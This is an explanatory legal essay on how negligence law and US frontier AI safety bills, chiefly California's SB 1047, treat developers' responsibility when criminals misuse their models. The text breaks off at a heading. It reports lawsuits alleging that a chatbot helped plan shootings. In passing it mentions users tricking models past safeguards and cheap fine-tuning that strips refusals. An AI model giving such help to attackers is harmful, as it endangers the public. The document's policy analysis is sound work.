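# Third-party misuse in frontier AI safety legislation

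## How negligence law treats a crime committed by someone else

Frontier AI safety laws aim to prevent very large harms by placing duties on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models with more computing power than a threshold set in the statute. California and New York have each enacted one, and legislators in both states and in Congress have written other bills that failed, were amended or are still pending. Much of the harm that worried these lawmakers would come through third-party misuse, in which someone other than the developer uses the model to do damage, usually on purpose and in breach of the criminal law. Whether the developer then owes the victims anything is first a question of negligence law, which state judges developed case by case long before such models existed.

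Suppose a man asks an AI model for help with a shooting. The model tells him when a certain building is busiest and what type of gun would suit. He shoots people there, and the survivors sue the company that developed the model. The company argues in its defense that the man committed the shooting.

American courts already have a similar case. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, advised the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, on the place, time, gun and ammunition, Fortune (2026) reported. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026. A company spokesperson replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers of a kind widely available on the public internet and had not encouraged anything illegal.

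### The elements of negligence

A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her damage. Lawyers divide causation into factual cause (whether the breach contributed to the harm) and legal cause (whether the harm is closely enough connected to the breach for the defendant to be liable), so there are five elements. In the example, damage is easy to show, but the stranger's crime complicates the other four elements.

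A negligence claim first requires a duty of care. The common law does not generally oblige anyone to protect a stranger from a third person or to report that person to the police, but it does oblige people to take care in their own conduct. The California Supreme Court held in *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016) that this includes taking care not to expose others to unreasonable risk through a third person's foreseeable conduct. A plaintiff therefore has a stronger case arguing that the company supplied a model that helps gunmen than arguing that it failed to report a gunman.

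The largest group of pending cases rests on the harder complaint, that OpenAI failed to warn of a threat. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counted 41 suits in federal court in California. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, relies on a California precedent that obliges psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist,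 that it had no duty to warn anyone, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot. In the Florida litigation, OpenAI also denies a duty to warn and argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

Even the governing law is in dispute in the Tumbler Ridge suits. OpenAI argued in September that the suits depend on British Columbian law and belong in that province's courts (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The judge's December 3 order dealt only with secrecy. She ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs but withheld those with guidance on weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

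Breach is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. For a developer, reasonable care might mean testing what the model will help with before release, training it to refuse certain requests, or watching for dangerous accounts. The likelihood of the crime matters here, as does its severity, because a reasonable company spends more on preventing a misuse that is likely and deadly than on one that is remote or trivial.

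Factual cause does not require the defendant to be the main cause of the harm. The Judicial Council of California, the policymaking body for the state's courts, publishes the standard instructions that judges read to civil juries, known as CACI. Under *CACI No. 430. Causation*, the defendant's negligence must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm. Any contribution that is more than negligible or theoretical counts as substantial. The notes in *430. Causation* cite *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), in which the jury put the defendant's share of the fault at 1.2 percent and the court let the figure stand. Under *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person was also a substantial factor, so it does not help the developer that the gunman was a far bigger cause than the model.

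The test can still rule out liability, because conduct is ordinarily not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. OpenAI's point about publicly available information matters most here. If the gunman would have found the same facts in ten minutes with a search engine and done the same thing, the model's answers made no difference. That is a question of evidence, and the answer will vary with the attack, since opening hours are much easier to find than a working method for making a pathogen more transmissible.

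### When the crime breaks the chain

Even if the survivors get past all of this, the company can still contest legal cause. The gunman is an intervening actor, a person whose act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. If his act also counts as a superseding cause, the company is not liable, even though its negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. This defence is all or nothing, and juries apportion fault under other instructions.

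Courts once came close to treating every crime as a superseding cause. Traces of that rule survive in California, where a Court of Appeal wrote as late as 1993 that criminal conduct will "ordinarily" supersede earlier negligence. Another panel had already written in 1979, in *Kane v. Hartford Accident and Indemnity Co.*, that the old rule had lost its "dogmatic rigidity". The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) print both passages. The instruction itself, which the council last revised in 2014, follows the later view. (A 2026 edition of the whole set is now current, as the council's *Updates & Resources* page (2026) records.)

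Under instruction 433 the defendant has to prove that

- the third party committed a crime or an intentional wrong, where anyone disputes this;
- the crime came after the defendant's own conduct;
- the defendant "did not know and could not have reasonably foreseen" that someone would be likely to exploit the situation it had created to commit this type of act.

In the example, the developer can easily prove the first two, so the outcome depends on the third. If its own staff tested the model for help with shootings before release, or its own monitors had flagged such conversations, it will struggle to convince a jury that it could not have foreseen a shooting. It might describe the crime narrowly and argue that nobody could have predicted this man, at this building, on this day. But the instruction refers to a type of act, and in ordinary negligence cases California courts require only that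 the general character of the event was foreseeable.

The defence is still easier to prove for a crime than for a third party's carelessness or other misconduct. In the general case, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) also requires the defendant to prove that the harm differed in kind from any it should have expected. Instruction 433, which covers crimes, has no such requirement. A developer that should have expected its carelessness to cause deaths, but not deaths by this sort of crime, could lose under 432 and win under 433.

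Under Instruction 432, the jury also considers whether the third party's conduct was "highly unusual" or "extraordinary". In *Campodonico v. State Auto Parks* (1970), a California court warned that such words can be misread. The test is right if "extraordinary" means unforeseeable. If it means something that an ordinary person would not do, nearly every serious crime qualifies, including foreseeable ones such as mass shootings, and nobody would be liable for failing to guard against one. The court rejected this second reading.

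Instruction 433 has a limit in claims that a product's design is defective, which plaintiffs can bring alongside negligence. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), a man threw a piece of concrete at a truck and killed someone, whose family blamed the design of the windshield. The court held that the trial judge should not have given the jury the test in 433, because the thrower had not picked the truck for its weak windshield. A gunman who asks a model for a plan is exploiting the feature that the plaintiffs complain of, so a developer could argue that *Collins* does not help the plaintiffs.

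### New York's test and the exception for foreseeable crime

New York's leading case, *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), involved a careless driver rather than a criminal. A contractor had protected a street excavation with a single wooden barricade. The driver, who had neglected to take his epilepsy medication, had a seizure and crashed through it. His car struck a worker and a kettle of boiling enamel, which splashed over the worker. The contractor blamed the driver, but the New York Court of Appeals upheld the jury's verdict for the worker.

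Under *Derdiarian*, a third person's act does not automatically sever the causal connection. That depends on whether the act was a normal or foreseeable consequence of the situation that the defendant's negligence created. An act may sever the connection if it is extraordinary in the circumstances, unforeseeable in the normal course of events, or independent of the defendant's conduct. The court contrasted an earlier case in which a rental company supplied a car with a faulty trunk lid, and another driver hit the customer when he stopped to fix it. The company was not liable for the collision. Its negligence had put the customer at the roadside, but the danger of a faulty lid does not come from other people's driving, whereas the danger of a weak barricade around a hole in the road does.

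The court therefore recognised an exception, under which an intervening act cannot be a superseding cause when the risk of it is "the very same risk which renders the actor negligent". It cited section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which a third person's act, "whether innocent, negligent, intentionally tortious, or criminal", does not prevent the defendant from being liable if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent. The Restatement is an influential summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, which published this part in 1965. The test in the Third Restatement is whether the harm came from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. It leads to much the same result, but courts in both states still cite the Second.

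The California Supreme Court adopted section 449 too, in *Landeros v. Flood* (1976). A doctor had failed to recognise that a small child's injuries came from beatings, the child went home, and the beatings resumed. The later beatings were crimes, and preventing them was the whole reason a careful doctor would have acted.

In the shooting example, releasing a model that helps people plan attacks would be careless only because somebody is likely to plan an attack with it. A jury that finds the developer negligent on that ground has therefore nearly found that section 449 applies, which leaves little room for the superseding-cause defence. The defence remains strong when the release was negligent for a different reason. Suppose a company carelessly released a model that makes mistakes about drug doses, and a poisoner exploited one. The release was careless because patients might honestly rely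 on the model, and murder is outside that hazard. In the core cases of misuse, though, the developer's better arguments are about duty, breach and factual cause.

New York's highest court has since applied *Derdiarian* to murder. *Scurry v New York City Hous. Auth* (Chief Judge Wilson, 2023) concerned two women whose killers had entered public housing through outside doors without working locks. The housing authority argued that the killers had targeted their victims and would have found a way in anyway. The court refused to hold that targeting was a superseding cause as a matter of law. Whether a lock would have stopped these men was a question of fact, and both cases could go to a jury. In one case, the attackers had tried the locked main entrance before walking round to a side door.

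The *Scurry* opinion accepted that a sufficiently elaborate crime could break the chain of causation, and cited robbers who had got into a house dressed as environmental workers, with helmets and test tubes. A user who spends weeks tricking a model past its safeguards is somewhat like those robbers, while one who asks directly and gets an answer is more like an intruder who walks in through an open side door. A larger difficulty in applying *Scurry* to AI is that the housing authority admitted its duty. Landlords in New York have long owed their tenants a working lock, but no comparable line of cases establishes what a developer owes to people who have never used its model.

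### What a statute can change

A legislature can address misuse by defining the harms its statute covers, by imposing a duty on the developer, or by giving someone a remedy. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating these separate steps as one. For example, an act might define a "covered disaster" as a hundred deaths caused with a model's help, including deaths caused by a criminal user. It might require developers to publish a plan for preventing covered disasters and let the attorney general seek fines from those who publish none. The definition would include misuse, but the developer's only duty would be to publish a plan, and the fines would go to the state. A widow who sued after an attack would still have to prove all five elements of negligence, and the developer could still plead the attacker's crime as a superseding cause.

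Whether victims gain anything from a statute depends largely on three legal devices, including private rights of action and savings clauses. A private right of action lets injured people sue under the statute itself. Without one, only the state can enforce the statute. A savings clause leaves other duties, rights or remedies in force, including those under the common law of negligence.

Under negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can establish breach of the duty of care, or create a presumption of it, in an ordinary private suit. California treats it as a presumption that the defendant can rebut, judging by the titles of the instructions listed by FormsWorkflow. The rule applied in *Derdiarian* was weaker. The trial judge let the jury count the violation of a town ordinance on barricades as some evidence of negligence. Under either rule, the violation helps the plaintiff prove breach,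 but the plaintiff must still prove causation.

The main texts, with their status in early December 2026, are these:

- **SB 1047 (California).** The legislature passed it in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. It never became law.
- **SB 53 (California).** Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It has been in force since January 1, 2026.
- **RISE Act (Congress).** Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced this bill to limit developers' liability in June 2025. It is not law.
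- **AI LEAD Act (Congress).** Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced this bill to let people sue AI developers under product liability rules in September 2025. It is not law.
- **RAISE Act (New York).** The legislature passed a first text in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and a 2026 amendment superseded the earlier wording. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

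## California's SB 1047: a duty to prevent harms that others might commit

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so its duties never took effect. The bill was a direct attempt to make developers take care to prevent other people from committing very large crimes with their models, and its wording shows how hard such a duty is to draft.

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), which prints the bill's successive versions, lists ten rounds of amendments. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The final version sent to the governor, called the enrolled text, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

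The bill applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It put duties on their developers, on operators of large computing clusters and on auditors, but not on users. A terrorist who misused a model would have been subject to ordinary criminal law, while SB 1047 dealt with what the developer should have done beforehand.

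### Critical harm

The developer's duties all refer back to "critical harm". Section 22602(g) defined this as any of four kinds of harm "caused or materially enabled by" a covered model or a derivative of one:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model conducts the attack or provides "precise instructions" for it;
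- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where its conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it (helping someone else to commit such a crime also counts);
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, would have fallen far short of this threshold. The exact gap is unclear because the bill never put a number on "mass casualties".

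The cyberattack category is narrower than the weapons category because a model's instructions for an attack must be precise, whereas any material help with a biological weapon is enough. A general explanation of how power grids fail would not qualify, even if an attacker learned a good deal from it.

This definition covers third-party misuse. A nerve gas attack would have counted as a critical harm even if a terrorist carried it out, as long as the model caused or materially enabled the attack. But the bill did not define "materially enable", and the phrase has at least two plausible meanings. It might cover any help that is more than trivial, which would put it close to the common law's substantial factor test, or it might cover only help that the attacker would have struggled to do without.

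Early drafts stated the stricter test explicitly, covering only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed that language in June because it thought the test would let some developers avoid responsibility too easily. Its example was an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not have applied to the robot's maker, since a person could just as easily have used a knife. The committee's replacement covered harms "caused or enabled" by a model, and "enabled" was changed to "materially enabled" later in the summer.

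The best evidence of what the drafters meant by "materially enable" is *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a memo by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill. Calvin considers a malicious actor who modifies a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. Calvin writes that ordinary tort law would not treat the original developer as having caused or materially enabled the harm, and that the bill was not intended to override that standard. The memo would not bind a court, but it suggests that "materially enable" was meant to track factual cause as the common law already understands it. If so, the phrase would have required the Attorney General to prove little more than a negligence plaintiff must. A developer could have argued for the stricter meaning,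 but it would have had to explain why legislators deleted the words that expressed it.

### What the definition excluded

Section 22602(g) also excluded three kinds of harm. The most contested exclusion covered harms that came from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" without the help of a covered model or derivative.

The June draft had excluded all information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". The committee that wrote this exclusion admitted that it was imperfect. It would in effect give AI models the protections that Section 230, the federal law on liability for online content, gives to the internet, and some of the information online might itself have come from another advanced model. The August amendments limited the exclusion to information accessible to an ordinary person. Calvin explained that information should no longer qualify for the exclusion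 if only people with highly specialized skills could find it. If a model synthesized obscure virology papers well enough for someone to assemble and release a bioweapon, that would be a critical harm, even though all the papers had been published.

The wording does not fully settle the matter. An ordinary person can usually download a virology paper but may not understand it. The text requires only that the information be accessible, so a developer would have argued that it doesn't matter whether the reader could use it. The Attorney General would have replied that the relevant information is the model's output, a finished protocol that appears in no single paper. On Calvin's example, the Attorney General has the better argument, because the synthesis is the part the attacker lacked. The case would have been much closer if the model had merely found one published paper and explained it in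 plain English.

This exclusion also departs from the common law. In a negligence suit, OpenAI's point about public information bears on whether the particular attacker would have done the same thing without the model. SB 1047's exclusion depended instead on whether an ordinary person could have found the information. A disaster could therefore have fallen outside the bill even if the attacker was too incompetent to find that information alone. If the information was beyond an ordinary person's reach, the exclusion would not have applied, even if the attacker was a trained virologist who could have worked everything out unaided. The developer would then have had to argue that its model did not "materially enable" someone so capable.

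The exclusion for combined software applied to harms from a model joined to other programs, if the model "did not materially contribute" to those programs' ability to cause harm. If an attacker used a covered model only to tidy up reports from a suite of hacking tools, the harm would fall outside the bill, because the tools would have been as dangerous without the model. The exclusion would not apply if the model picked the targets and wrote the code. The phrase "materially contribute" appears nowhere else in the bill, and it describes what the model adds to another program rather than setting a general test of a developer's responsibility for an attack.

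Finally, the bill excluded harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. The word "storage" would have mattered in cases of theft. If a criminal gang stole a dangerous model from a company's badly secured server and used it to attack a water system, the company's storage might well have materially enabled the attack, even though the company never released the model.

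### The developer's duties

The duties in § 22603 began before training. A developer had to have reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-resourced and expert adversaries. It had to be able to promptly shut down the models it controlled. It also had to write, follow and publish (with redactions) a safety and security protocol, which set out how it would test for the risk of critical harm and what would lead it to shut a model down. The protocol had to cover later modification too. The bill defined "post-training modification" to include removing a model's safeguards against hazardous misuse, so a developer could not test its model only with the safeguards on.

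Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, or releasing it, the developer then had to

- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
- keep records of its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent such harm;
- take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harms resulting from them, back to the model.

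Section 22603(c) also prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This was the bill's strongest provision on misuse, since it could have required a company to withhold a finished model because of what third parties might do with it.

Unlike the duty to implement safeguards, the prohibition does not mention reasonable care. A developer might therefore have tested carefully, concluded in good faith that the risk was small, and been wrong. It would have argued that it had not broken the law, because a risk is reasonable if a careful company would have taken it. The Attorney General could have answered that the provision concerns the size of the risk, and that the developer's diligence is irrelevant. Legislators had strengthened this provision in June. The earlier version required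 developers to "refrain" from such releases, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that this only obliged them to try their best.

The obligations continued after release. Developers had to review their safeguards every year and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor annually. Each year, a senior officer also had to sign a statement to the Attorney General that assessed the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, and the risk that the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. Developers had 72 hours to report safety incidents, including the theft or malicious use of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves).

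### Models that other people had altered

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can change its behavior by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new data. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models were the hardest case for SB 1047 because the developer cannot recall a copy or monitor how others use it.

The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for unmodified copies of a covered model, copies modified by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. Several duties, including the duty to be able to shut derivatives down and the duty to report incidents, applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The core duties applied whoever held the copy. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm, and could not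 release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would do so. An open-weight developer would have had to take almost all of this care before publication, because it could do little afterwards.

Under SB 1047, responsibility for a model passed to anyone who fine-tuned it using more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The altered model became a new covered model, and whoever had fine-tuned it became its developer. Calvin described the $10 million figure as a permanent protection for the open-source community, because no agency could lower it and anyone who spent less would have no obligations.

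Read literally, SB 1047 leaves out some fine-tuned copies that one would expect to remain the original developer's responsibility. Under section 22602(f)(3), a fine-tuned copy is a derivative only if the fine-tuning used computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" *exceeds* $10 million. This wording appears in both the official print of the enrolled bill and the amended version of August 22, so it is not a copying error. The bill's own figures price 10^26 operations at $100 million, which implies that $10 million buys 10^25 operations. At that price, the clause would cover fine-tuning between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations and miss everything cheaper.

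Inexpensive fine-tuning matters for misuse because a criminal does not need to spend $10 million to remove a model's refusals. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

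A court would probably have interpreted the clause to close this gap. Section 7 required courts to construe the bill liberally to effectuate its purposes, and leaving out nearly every malicious fine-tune would have defeated one of them. The Attorney General could also have avoided the problem by arguing that the original model had materially enabled the harm, since the altered copy was made from it. But a developer facing a large penalty would certainly have argued for the literal reading, which the text supported.

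Critics objected to the policy as much as to the drafting. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of industry groups against the bill, argued that holding developers responsible for uses beyond their control would make it hard to publish model weights at all, and that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis of the bill, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm by "subsequent third parties". The June draft made a developer responsible for its model's safety even after fine-tuning with up to nearly a third of the original computing power, and the Assembly committee wrote that it was not clear that developers could ensure this.

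An exclusion added in August for harms unconnected with the developer's own activities partly answered these objections. The developer was not responsible if the original model had contributed nothing significant to the altered copy's dangerous ability. The exclusion did not help a developer whose model supplied that ability and whose only defense was that someone else had unlocked it.

### Enforcement

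Under § 22606 of the bill, only the Attorney General could sue developers for misuse. Victims had no private right of action, although § 22608 preserved any claims they already had under other law.

The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for a violation "that causes" death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety". For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for any later violation. For a model that qualified through its original training, these maximums would have been at least $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would have gone into a state law enforcement fund. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, monetary damages, punitive damages and legal fees. The enrolled text did not specify whose losses the Attorney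 General could claim or who would receive the damages, although an earlier draft had referred to "persons aggrieved".

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four things:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with similarly powerful models;
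- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

Under the bill, these factors were "relevant but not conclusive". Showing that its competitors were equally lax would have helped a company's defense but would not have been enough on its own.

Section 22606(c) limited developers' ability to shift liability to their customers by contract. A developer's terms of service can require a customer to reimburse it for any liability arising from the customer's use. Under the bill, a contract term was void if it waived liability for a violation of SB 1047, or shifted that liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. Suppose a software company builds a chemistry assistant on a covered model, and one of its customers makes a weapon with it. The developer could not have used its contract with the software company to pass on its SB 1047 penalty. Terms allocating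 other liability, such as ordinary negligence claims, were unaffected, and developers could still ban misuse in their terms and close the accounts of people who broke them.

### Where the criminal could still have been the cause

The enrolled text did not rule out treating a criminal's act as a superseding cause. Whether a developer could have used that argument would have depended on the relief the Attorney General sought.

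Neither an injunction nor a penalty based on imminent risk required a completed harm, so no third party had to have committed a crime. If releasing a model without safeguards was itself an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sued before any terrorist tried to use the model.

Penalties for actual harm were different, because the bill required a violation "that causes" the harm. A developer's best argument would have been that its violation was not a factual cause, since many violations would have had nothing to do with an attack. For example, a company that missed its annual audit would have broken the law, but the missed audit would not have caused a death if the attacker got past the safeguards with a trick that no auditor would have caught.

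The developer could also have argued from a difference in wording. The drafters wrote "cause or materially enable" throughout the definitions and duties, but only "causes" in the penalty clause. Courts often assume that legislators who change their words mean to change the meaning. On that reading, a violation that merely helped a murderer would not have been enough for a penalty. The Attorney General would have answered that the safeguards were meant to prevent other people's attacks, so a penalty clause that stopped applying whenever someone attacked would make little sense. Section 449 of the Restatement follows similar logic, since a defendant who was negligent because of the risk that a third party would act in a certain way is not excused when the third party does so. The Attorney General's answer seems stronger, but a judge would have had to decide because the text did not settle the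 question.

If the case reached a jury under California's instruction on criminal acts, the developer would have had to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen this type of crime. SB 1047 would have made that much harder, because it would have required the developer to assess the risk of such crimes before release and send the Attorney General a signed assessment every year. A company that had written down the risk of its model helping to make nerve agents could hardly have called a nerve agent attack unforeseeable. But an honest and thorough assessment that found no such capability would have been good evidence for the defense.

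In practice, much of the argument about the criminal would have moved from causation to breach. If the criminal had needed weeks of skilled manipulation to get the model's help, the developer would have argued that it took reasonable care and that the criminal was exceptionally capable. If the court had agreed and found no unreasonable risk in the release, it would have found no violation and would not have reached the question of superseding cause.

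### How the amendments changed the treatment of misuse

Early drafts of the bill defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's capability "to be used to enable" one of the listed harms. A capability counted even if it appeared only after third-party experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it, so developers had to consider what skilled outsiders could make of their models. Before training began, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out such capabilities. If it could not, the full set of safeguards applied.

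Earlier drafts of the bill referred more directly to the person who might misuse a model. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the March 2024 version, a developer had to hold back a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that "an individual" could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The developer also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that harms could be traced to "any user responsible". The June amendments dropped the term "hazardous capability", the clause about outside experts, and both references to the person misusing the model. They referred instead to what the model might "cause or enable". This probably changed the wording more than the substance, because developers still had to test for the effects of later modification. But it made the bill read as though models did harm by themselves, since only the word "enable" implied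 a human attacker.

In August the standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Under the June text, a developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. Under that draft, this did not mean full or practical certainty, but the standard was still about results, so a company that did everything sensible might not have met it. Reasonable care is about the developer's conduct. Calvin explained that the standard changed because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. The difference could have decided cases about misuse, where a determined opponent is looking for the one weakness that the developer missed.

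The other large change in August concerned lawsuits brought before any harm had happened. The AI developer Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23 that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. Under the existing draft, the state could seek large penalties from a company for an inadequate protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought this was premature in a field with no settled best practices. It wanted to allow enforcement before harm only if a company had failed to adopt, publish or implement a protocol, had lied about it, or had created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

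Anthropic objected to much of the bill's enforcement provisions but accepted its central idea about misuse. In its letter, it proposed that if a catastrophe occurred and flaws in a developer's protocol had "materially contributed" to it, the developer should share liability "even if the catastrophe was partly precipitated by a downstream actor". Anthropic argued that developers, unlike the makers of ordinary tools, can train their products to refuse. The Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, wanted whoever intended the harm to bear the liability.

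Anthropic estimated that legislators met it about halfway. They limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk, and made the quality of a developer's safety protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. They also dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, though some of its powers went to an existing agency. But they kept the category of "other grave harms", which Anthropic had called vague and wanted removed.

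They also left the Attorney General able to seek an injunction before any harm occurred. In the March version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee described it, injunctions and similar orders were available only after harm or in the face of imminent risk, while penalties had no such condition. The enrolled text applied the condition to penalties instead of injunctions. Calvin answered that the bar for injunctions would stay high because California courts already grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

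On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain and still thought the power to seek injunctions could lead to overreach. It counted the bill's treatment of misuse among the benefits. In its reading, the bill "clarifies existing tort law" so that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks, and ties their liability to the quality of their protocols. This somewhat overstates the text, though it fairly describes what the bill would have encouraged. The four factors applied to reasonable care under § 22603, in a suit by the Attorney General. The bill did not require courts to use them in a victim's negligence claim.

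### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticized the bill for not considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He argued that regulation should be based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

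Newsom hardly discussed misuse in his veto message. He did not mention material enablement, derivatives, open weights or liability for other people's crimes. He came closest when he called for clear and enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors", but he might have meant careless companies as easily as criminals. His point about smaller models bears on misuse indirectly, because a terrorist can choose a model below the threshold. That is a reason to cover more developers, but it does not suggest that the bill demanded too much of those it already covered.

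Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. So the veto is poor evidence that the state had rejected holding developers responsible for third-party misuse. Similarly, when Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, it attributed SB 1047's problems to its "prescriptive technical mandates" rather than to that responsibility, and welcomed SB 53's reliance on disclosure.

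## The kitchen-knife analogy and the replies to it

Several opponents of SB 1047 argued during 2024 that a model is a tool, and that nobody sues the maker of a kitchen knife over a stabbing. Newsom's veto message did not take up this argument, but people now use it against other proposals.

### Knives, motors and spreadsheets

After the August 2024 amendments, a reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge asked whether AI is like a knife, which people can use to share bread or to kill. Another reader replied that it was more like nuclear technology.

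Better-known critics compared AI models to other tools. On his blog on April 29, 2024, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who wrote that a model's creator can no more rule out harmful use than the developer of "a web browser, calculator, or word processor" could. In June, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2024) used the example of an electric motor in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable whenever "anyone uses a motor in a harmful way", they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, published in From the New World, later reprinted Ng's passage to argue for federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

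David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had until recently advised the White House on AI, made the latest prominent version of the argument in May 2026. He told a Politico podcast that Microsoft isn't liable when a money launderer uses Excel, and that AI companies shouldn't take the blame for criminals either (Gerrit De Vynck, *Who takes responsibility for AI?*, 2026).

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

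1. A general-purpose tool has mostly lawful uses.
2. Its maker cannot control what buyers do with it.
3. A criminal who misuses it freely chooses to do so.
4. So the law should punish the criminal and regulate particular uses, and should not hold the maker responsible.

### Mostly lawful uses

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) compared AI models to explosives in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, the day after Ng's attack on the bill. People mostly use explosives lawfully, yet the law regulates how companies make and distribute them, who may buy them and what sellers must report. Nobody in the debate seriously disputes that people mostly use AI models lawfully too, but that doesn't settle much until one also knows how bad the unlawful uses are and whether a precaution would spoil the lawful ones.

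Lawful uses matter to the choice between kinds of liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, the developer would have to pay for the theft. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually all courts would reject that result. A general-purpose technology benefits many people who never pay its developer, so making the developer pay for every harm would discourage useful releases.

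That is a good argument for negligence over strict liability, but it doesn't justify immunity. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should owe nothing for foreseeable misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", and cites Ng as someone who appears to hold it. Ng's imaginary motor law is also much harsher than any version of SB 1047. Ng was attacking an earlier draft, but even that draft covered only very large harms, as acknowledged in the letter.

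### Regulating uses instead of the technology

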